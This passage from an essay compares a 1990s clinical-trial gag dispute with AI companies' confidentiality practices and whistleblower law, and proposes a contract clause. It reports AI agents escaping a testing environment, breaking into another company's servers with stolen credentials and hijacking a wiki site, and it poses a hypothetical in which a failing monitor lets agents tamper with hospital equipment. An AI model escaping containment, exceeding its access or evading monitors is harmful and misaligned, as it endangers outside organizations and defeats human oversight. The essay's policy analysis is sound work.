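The most recent case involves confidentiality rather than disparagement. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, got six days of access, which critics called too little. METR published a detailed report in late August.

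About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The three then posted a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promises to let outside safety monitors into the company and to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models.

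Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him but gave no further details, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

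OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what the researchers had shared. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That could be a real security matter or a technical detail that METR needed to understand the break-in. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing what the material was, who received it and what the company's rules said about it.

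Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, went further than the evidence when he wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". Apotex's own letters show that it was trying to keep Olivieri from disclosing a specific finding. Korbak, Wang and Balesni have not publicly identified a danger that they reported and OpenAI wanted to hide. Still, Apotex later changed its stated reason for ending the trials, so a company's first explanation deserves some suspicion. OpenAI's explanation has stayed the same so far, but it is vague enough to fit almost any set of facts.

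### The cases side by side

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between Olivieri's case and those at AI companies, so the one in this table is new.

| | Olivieri, 1996–97 | OpenAI exit agreements | DeepMind clause | OpenAI dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the restraint | Apotex, the trials' sponsor | The employer, on departure | The employer, on hiring | The employer |
| What it covered | Disclosing trial information without consent | All criticism, for life, and the agreement's existence | All criticism, for life | Sensitive company information; OpenAI has not said what |
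| Penalty | Threatened lawsuit; Apotex also ended the trials | Loss of vested equity | Possible legal action | Loss of the job |
| Who was at risk | Her patients, and others taking the drug | The public | The public | The public; perhaps organizations that AI agents might attack |
| Who had a duty to warn | Olivieri, as physician and investigator | No employee, by profession | No employee, by profession | No employee, by profession |
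| Who paid for the defence | The CMPA, the physicians' defence association | No known lawsuit; Kokotajlo risked his own equity | No known lawsuit | Not publicly known |

The cases differ most in duty and defence. The AI researchers had no professional obligation like Olivieri's to cite, and no known equivalent of the CMPA to defend them. When Kokotajlo refused, he had to be ready to bear the whole financial loss himself.

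### Threats that nobody carries out

Apotex never took its early threats to court, as far as Brody could recall. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Wilkins reports doubts that Google's leaders would ever invoke the DeepMind clause or could legally do so. One might conclude that these clauses do little harm.

But a person deciding whether to speak can't be sure that the company won't act. They have to weigh a small chance of losing most of what they own, plus legal fees they might owe even if they won. The company loses almost nothing by leaving the clause in the contract. The only sure way to find out whether a court would enforce it is to break it. A DeepMind employee told the Washington Post that the purpose of even an unenforceable clause is "to basically intimidate people".

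Apotex's letters had this effect on Koren, who took his name off the 1996 conference papers, and for a time on Olivieri, who withdrew her Malta summary even though no confidentiality clause covered it. Brody thought that long before Apotex sued in 2008, it had also frightened other scientists, who had seen what happened to someone who defied a sponsor.

OpenAI's agreement also barred signatories from mentioning it, which made it more effective because they could not easily discuss it with each other or find out that others also objected. The secrecy misled outsiders too, since they could not tell whether a former employee had no criticism of OpenAI or was not free to voice it. That difference matters a great deal when the former employee now advises a government on AI.

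One former OpenAI researcher, however, who had signed the agreement and later worked at METR, wrote that the threat to equity had never affected any of their decisions, and that the idea of the company suing over reasonable criticism had seemed absurd. The researcher had probably been influenced by wanting a reputation for keeping agreements, so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information. They thought the non-disparagement clause did less to suppress criticism than either ordinary confidentiality agreements or the companies' informal power, for instance to cut back on joint research or make life harder for a critic's colleagues.

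This is one person's account, and people who felt more frightened may have been less willing to write about it. But it is consistent with the dismissals, where OpenAI didn't need a ban on criticism. The account suggests that abolishing non-disparagement clauses, the easiest reform to ask for, would leave much of the pressure in place. Most of what a safety researcher could usefully disclose would still be confidential.

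### Where the comparison breaks down

The argument from informed consent was strong in Olivieri's case because she was warning her own patients, who could stop taking the drug. Most people whom a dangerous AI system might harm never consented to the risk and can't opt out of it. A researcher can warn them only by going public, and informed consent is a much weaker argument for doing that.

But some AI risks have identifiable victims. By early October 2026, according to Nolan, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organizations to misbehavior by its agents. It had also reportedly known for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed this only after independent researchers revealed it. The operators of a hijacked site are in a similar position to Olivieri's patients, because they face a specific harm and can act on a warning. Her case would be a much better precedent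 for an employee who knew about such an incident while the company stayed silent than for one with general worries about a future model. Nothing public shows that the three dismissed researchers were in that situation.

Olivieri was also following a directive from the chair of the research ethics board, so Apotex was in effect asking her to disobey an independent authority. METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation and on OpenAI's terms, and had no authority to order an employee to tell anyone anything. Korbak can say that talking to METR was part of his job, but OpenAI decided what his job included.

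Olivieri did not work for Apotex, which could end the trials but could not dismiss her from the Hospital. *Nancy Olivieri* (Srinivasan, 2024) describes the company's contribution as supplemental support for research that she had initiated. An AI company usually employs the researcher and owns the model, the test results and the computers. It can therefore punish the researcher more easily, but it also has a better claim to confidentiality, since employees see much that is unrelated to any one safety question, including product plans and other people's work.

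The most difficult difference is in the kind of information being kept secret. Olivieri wanted to disclose liver iron measurements and biopsy results. Publishing them could hurt Apotex's sales, and a false alarm could hurt patients, but the data couldn't help anyone carry out an attack. Details of an AI company's infrastructure might help someone steal a model or break into the company's systems, and a description of how a model gets around its safeguards might help people misuse it. An AI company can therefore have a good reason for secrecy that Apotex never had, but it can also use that reason as an excuse to hide embarrassing facts.

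Balesni's answer was to remove the sensitive details before sharing. That may often be right, but an expert in monitoring AI systems may still misjudge which facts about a data center would help an attacker. The company's security staff can judge that better, but they work for the company that the disclosure might embarrass.

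## What protects a researcher who discloses a risk, in clinical trials and in AI?

The CAUT inquiry also had to decide which risks a researcher may reveal and which secrets a company may keep. For drugs, it could separate the two fairly clearly. Clinical research has since adopted parts of its answer, while AI law is newer and protects fewer kinds of disclosure.

### The rule CAUT proposed

CAUT's first recommendation was that no one, including a sponsor, should be able to stop investigators from disclosing the risks they find. It said investigators must be free to tell study participants, the research group, other doctors giving the treatment, ethics boards, regulators and the scientific community. They would keep this freedom after a trial ended if patients were still taking the drug, as Olivieri's were in 1997. The inquiry's model contract wording made disclosure a responsibility as well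 as a right.

The one condition was that the investigator believed there was a reasonable basis for identifying the risk. A sponsor could still keep some things secret, such as a drug's chemical structure and how to synthesize and encapsulate it. These details would interest a competitor but are of little use to a patient deciding whether to keep taking the drug.

The list leaves out the press. The inquiry thought Olivieri's public criticism of Apotex had served the public interest, but it wanted every contract to guarantee the freedom to warn people with some role in the treatment or the science.

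The Hospital's ethics board had approved the LA-01 trial without looking at the contract, so CAUT wanted boards to review contracts as well as protocols, and to refuse approval if they found an inappropriate confidentiality clause. A board could leave the contracts to the institution's research office if the board checked a sample of them every year. Boards would also have to see a plan for patients' care in case the sponsor ended the trial early.

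A hospital with strict rules might lose its trials to a more lenient one, so CAUT proposed a single national policy for medical faculties and teaching hospitals. An oversight body would receive every industry contract and be funded by a levy on those contracts. Public funders would withhold money from institutions that did not comply. Health Canada would also forbid sponsors to ask for restrictions on disclosing risks, and investigators to accept them, so that nobody could give up the freedom to disclose in exchange for a grant.

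### What institutions adopted

In early 2001, before the inquiry reported, the University of Toronto's medical faculty and all eight of its teaching hospitals agreed on common principles for contracts with sponsors, which removed the incentive to shop around within the city. The University's policy requires contracts for research on people to allow disclosure of results to participants and ethics boards, among others.

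Hospitals elsewhere in Ontario followed with shared principles. The *Clinical Studies Agreement Statement of Principles*, from the Council of Academic Hospitals of Ontario (CAHO), built on a document by contract staff from several Toronto hospitals, including Olivieri's. The drafters had first hoped for one standard contract, but they doubted that drug companies with different interests and foreign head offices would all accept it. Under the principles, each hospital still negotiates the wording of its own contracts.

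The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted a rule against sponsor control in September 2001. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of the rule under which investigators should avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish. Editors may reject a paper if the sponsor controlled the right to publish it.

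Canada's national research ethics policy now deals with contracts too. In its chapter on how institutions should run ethics review, the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2018)* has a section on reviewing contracts between sponsors and researchers. The clinical trials chapter of the current edition, *TCPS 2 (2022)*, covers safety monitoring and reporting new information.

### Did restrictions become rarer?

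Kasenda and colleagues examined 647 trial protocols that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to block or at least review a paper. The wording was often too ambiguous to tell which right the company had.

In a later Danish study, *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) used freedom of information requests to obtain documents for 42 trials approved in 2012 and 2013. They found publication constraints in 29 of the 32 fully industry-sponsored trials (91%), about the same share as in earlier Danish samples of company-initiated trials (91% in 1994–95 and 93% in 2004). The share across all 42 trials was lower, at 71% (30 trials), because the other ten had only partial industry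 backing and just one of them had constraints.

In 13 of the 42 trials, investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments on a paper. In 23, the sponsor could stop the trial for any reason, as Apotex did. None of the consent forms for the 30 restricted trials mentioned the restriction.

Both studies show that sponsors kept considerable control over publication after 2001, at least in the countries studied. The figures don't show that nine in ten investigators are under a gag like Olivieri's, because they count a right to read a manuscript before publication as a constraint, and that right can be harmless. The studies also measured limits on publishing, not on telling patients or regulators. A hospital could guarantee that every investigator may warn patients immediately and still sign contracts that count toward the 91%.

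They also suggest why the journal editors' rule had limited effect. Kasenda and colleagues matched 268 protocols to published articles, and 197 of the articles (74%) did not mention the agreement. In 25 articles the authors' statements suggested they had been free to publish, but 18 of their protocols contained a restriction. Editors who rely on what authors tell them will miss many restrictions.

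Some protocols are about as strict as the 1993 Apotex contract. The protocol for a back pain trial, *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, forbids investigators to disclose any trial data to anyone without the sponsor's written consent. The protocol for a motor neurone disease trial, *Efficacy and safety of Lenzumestrocel (Neuronata-R® inj.)*, forbids investigators to make any results public unless the sponsor agrees in writing. Safety reporting rules may well override such wording in an emergency, but the investigator has to know that and be willing to rely on it.

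Better contract wording isn't always enough either. An oncologist interviewed for *Barriers to publishing early phase clinical trials* said sponsors' contractual promises to publish are "never, ever upheld". Investigators in that study felt they lacked the knowledge and resources to enforce such promises.

### California's law

AI companies have no equivalent of a research ethics board that must approve their work, so their employees depend more on whistleblower law. California's law matters most, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. In September 2025 the state enacted SB 53, which applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

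SB 53 creates two levels of protection, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Any employee may report a violation of law, including of SB 53 itself. For example, SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish and follow a safety framework, so an employee who reasonably believes that their company is breaking its framework may report it. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a danger that breaks no law. Nobody yet knows whether this category includes only a small safety team or also, say, everyone who works on information security.

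The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

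Covered employees may report a problem to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate it. According to the text on FindLaw, a company may not use a contract or policy to prevent these disclosures. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up.

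SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported every month and report to directors every quarter. That would have been useful to Olivieri, whose complaints to the Hospital produced little for more than two years. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that a person needs only good faith to use the channel, while protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause for the belief she reports. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated.

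Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although companies often use them to test models. Early drafts were broader, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, so an employee's lawsuit is the more serious deterrent.

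### The federal bill

Six U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect reports about violations of federal law, about security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and about a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. It would cover employees, former employees and contractors, who could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. No contract could waive these rights, and someone who won a case would get their job back with double back pay.

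*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reported in August that the bill was still before Congress. Two of its sponsors had offered nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which gave the proposal a better chance of a vote.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the phrase about an appropriate response would require employees to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's reaction. Almost any reaction would give the company a defence, so they want Congress to delete the phrase. Giving a company a chance to fix a problem first has some merit, but a time limit would do that with less uncertainty.

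### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 is older than these other protections and in some ways broader. It covers employees, agency staff and many contractors who reasonably believe that they are acting in the public interest and that, for example, someone has broken a legal obligation or even one person's health or safety is in danger. They can tell their employer or a regulator on an official list, but Britain has no general AI regulator, so an AI researcher has to find a listed one whose remit covers the concern.

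Workers in the UK can even go to the press, under stricter conditions. They must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. They must normally have told the employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances. Some of these conditions do not apply if the matter is exceptionally serious. A contract term is void so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure, which limits how far DeepMind can enforce its lifetime clause in London.

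The European Union's AI Act applies the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive protects employees and others, including contractors, suppliers' staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They can report inside the company or to a public authority, and may go public if the authority does not act in time, usually within three months, or if there is imminent danger. The directive's main limitation is that it covers only breaches of EU law and conduct that defeats the law's purpose, so it does not protect a researcher who reports a danger involving neither.

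### A fault that breaks no law

Suppose a company's AI agents manage software at several hospitals. A researcher in its San Francisco office finds that a monitor meant to stop the agents from tampering with other systems often fails. She thinks an agent could switch off equipment and kill several patients. Her manager agrees that the fault is real but will not delay the next release to fix it. No statute sets a standard for the monitor, and the company has never described it in public. She tells a regulator, then an outside evaluator, then a newspaper. The table also shows how a colleague with the same information would fare in London or Paris.

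| Law | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not protected; several deaths fall below the threshold | Not protected | Not protected |
| US federal bill | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific and the company's response was inadequate | Not protected | Not protected |
| Britain | Protected if the regulator is on the list and the matter is in its remit | Protected if the company's own procedure authorizes it; otherwise much as for a newspaper | Possibly protected, under the stricter conditions |
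| European Union | Protected if she reasonably believes there is a breach of the AI Act | Probably not protected | As for a regulator, and only if the authority fails to act or the danger is imminent |

In California, whether she is protected depends on facts that have little to do with how serious the fault is. If she expected 60 deaths and worked on safety, she could go to the Attorney General. If the company's published framework had promised a working monitor, she could report the broken promise whatever her job. Employees therefore have less to report when their company promises less in public. The Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's law, by contrast, protects reports of significant danger even to one person.

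A protected report might not achieve much either. According to the same analysis, California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. A report may achieve more in Europe, because the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and leaving a known fault in place might breach that duty.

### Should the law protect talking to outsiders?

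After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, said that California law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Nolan quotes him as adding that the law "probably shouldn't" protect the latter. Bullock said this did not settle whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the researchers.

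Bullock gave no reasons there, but there are plausible ones. Unlike a public authority, a private group may have no legal duties about how it handles secrets. Almost any group could also call itself a safety organization, so an employee who wanted to help a competitor could pick one that suited that purpose.

Gitau and colleagues disagree. They argue that under the federal bill, people whose reports bring no action must either keep using a channel that has failed or lose all protection by going public. They would protect public disclosure if official channels had not acted within a reasonable time, if the danger was serious and imminent, or if reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or evidence being hidden. They would not protect disclosure of classified information. They acknowledge that no American law protects employees who go directly to the public, but the conditions they propose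 are close to those in Britain and the EU.

The case for outside disclosure also rests on how companies have behaved. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue that a company left to police itself will share only what it wants to. They cite incidents involving OpenAI's agents that became public only after outsiders found them. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps people who disclose such risks, and is also an author of the other two articles in favor of stronger protection, so the three articles are not independent of each other.

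Bullock's view is persuasive for a private group that the employee picks herself, but much weaker for an evaluator that the company has invited in, because the company has chosen the recipient and can set terms for handling secrets. In September 2026, AI companies committed in a White House accord to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. That commitment will achieve little if employees can lose their jobs for answering the evaluator's questions. Gitau and colleagues' amendment would protect evaluators' own staff when they report a danger, but not the company employee who told them about it.

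### A clause for an AI contract

Employers can make CAUT's first recommendation a term of employment. The version below treats a failed safeguard as a risk, just as the inquiry treated an ineffective drug as one. It also refers to the people and organizations that an AI system threatens, instead of patients.

> (1) No Company policy or agreement with the Company stops the Employee, during or after employment, from disclosing a risk of serious harm from the Company's AI systems if the Employee has a reasonable basis for believing that the risk exists. The failure of a safeguard counts as a risk. (2) The Employee may tell the Company's directors and safety staff, any public authority concerned with the risk, any outside evaluator working with the Company under a written agreement, and anyone whom the risk directly threatens. (3) The Employee may tell the public if the Company and a public authority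 have known of the risk for 60 days without acting adequately, or if the danger is imminent and telling those listed in (2) cannot avert it in time. (4) The Employee may not disclose model weights, source code, passwords, or details that would help someone cause the harm, but may give this material to a public authority through a secure channel if the authority needs it to assess the risk. (5) The Company may not dismiss or sue the Employee, or withhold pay or equity, because of a disclosure that this clause allows.

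In the example, the researcher could warn the hospitals immediately, and they could disconnect the agents the same day. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect her for warning them.

Paragraph 4 protects weights and code, which correspond to a drug's structure and synthesis. But the clause lets an employee reveal that an unreleased model can do something dangerous, and competitors may infer from this what the company has achieved. A company would object that this exposes trade secrets, but the clause should still allow it. Apotex also had a commercial interest in keeping its drug's failures quiet, and CAUT gave that interest no weight against a warning about risk.

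The security objection is harder to answer. Telling the public that a monitor fails may encourage attackers to look for the weakness, even without details. Software researchers face the same problem and usually tell the manufacturer first, then publish after a deadline. Paragraph 3 is based on this practice. A weakness in an AI model may have no quick fix, so 60 days could be too short, but a much longer period would let a company keep selling a dangerous product while it promised a repair.

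Under paragraph 4, someone also has to judge which details would help an attacker, because its list can't settle cases like the infrastructure details reportedly at issue in the OpenAI dismissals. An employee who is unsure should be able to ask someone outside the company's management. Gitau and colleagues describe an AIWI service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This could help with general questions, but the experts can't clear details for release without seeing them.

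Few companies are likely to offer such a clause unless their competitors do too, a problem CAUT wanted a national policy to solve. A statute could make the clause compulsory. Gitau and colleagues suggest copying a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule that forbids companies to impede reports to the commission, including through confidentiality agreements. The broad gag clause would then be unlawful, so an employee would not have to break it to test whether it is enforceable.

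An AI researcher would still need money for a lawyer if the company fought her. The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers defence grants and helps people find lawyers, some of whom work for free. She would have to apply for that help, whereas Olivieri already belonged to the Canadian Medical Protective Association when Apotex threatened her.
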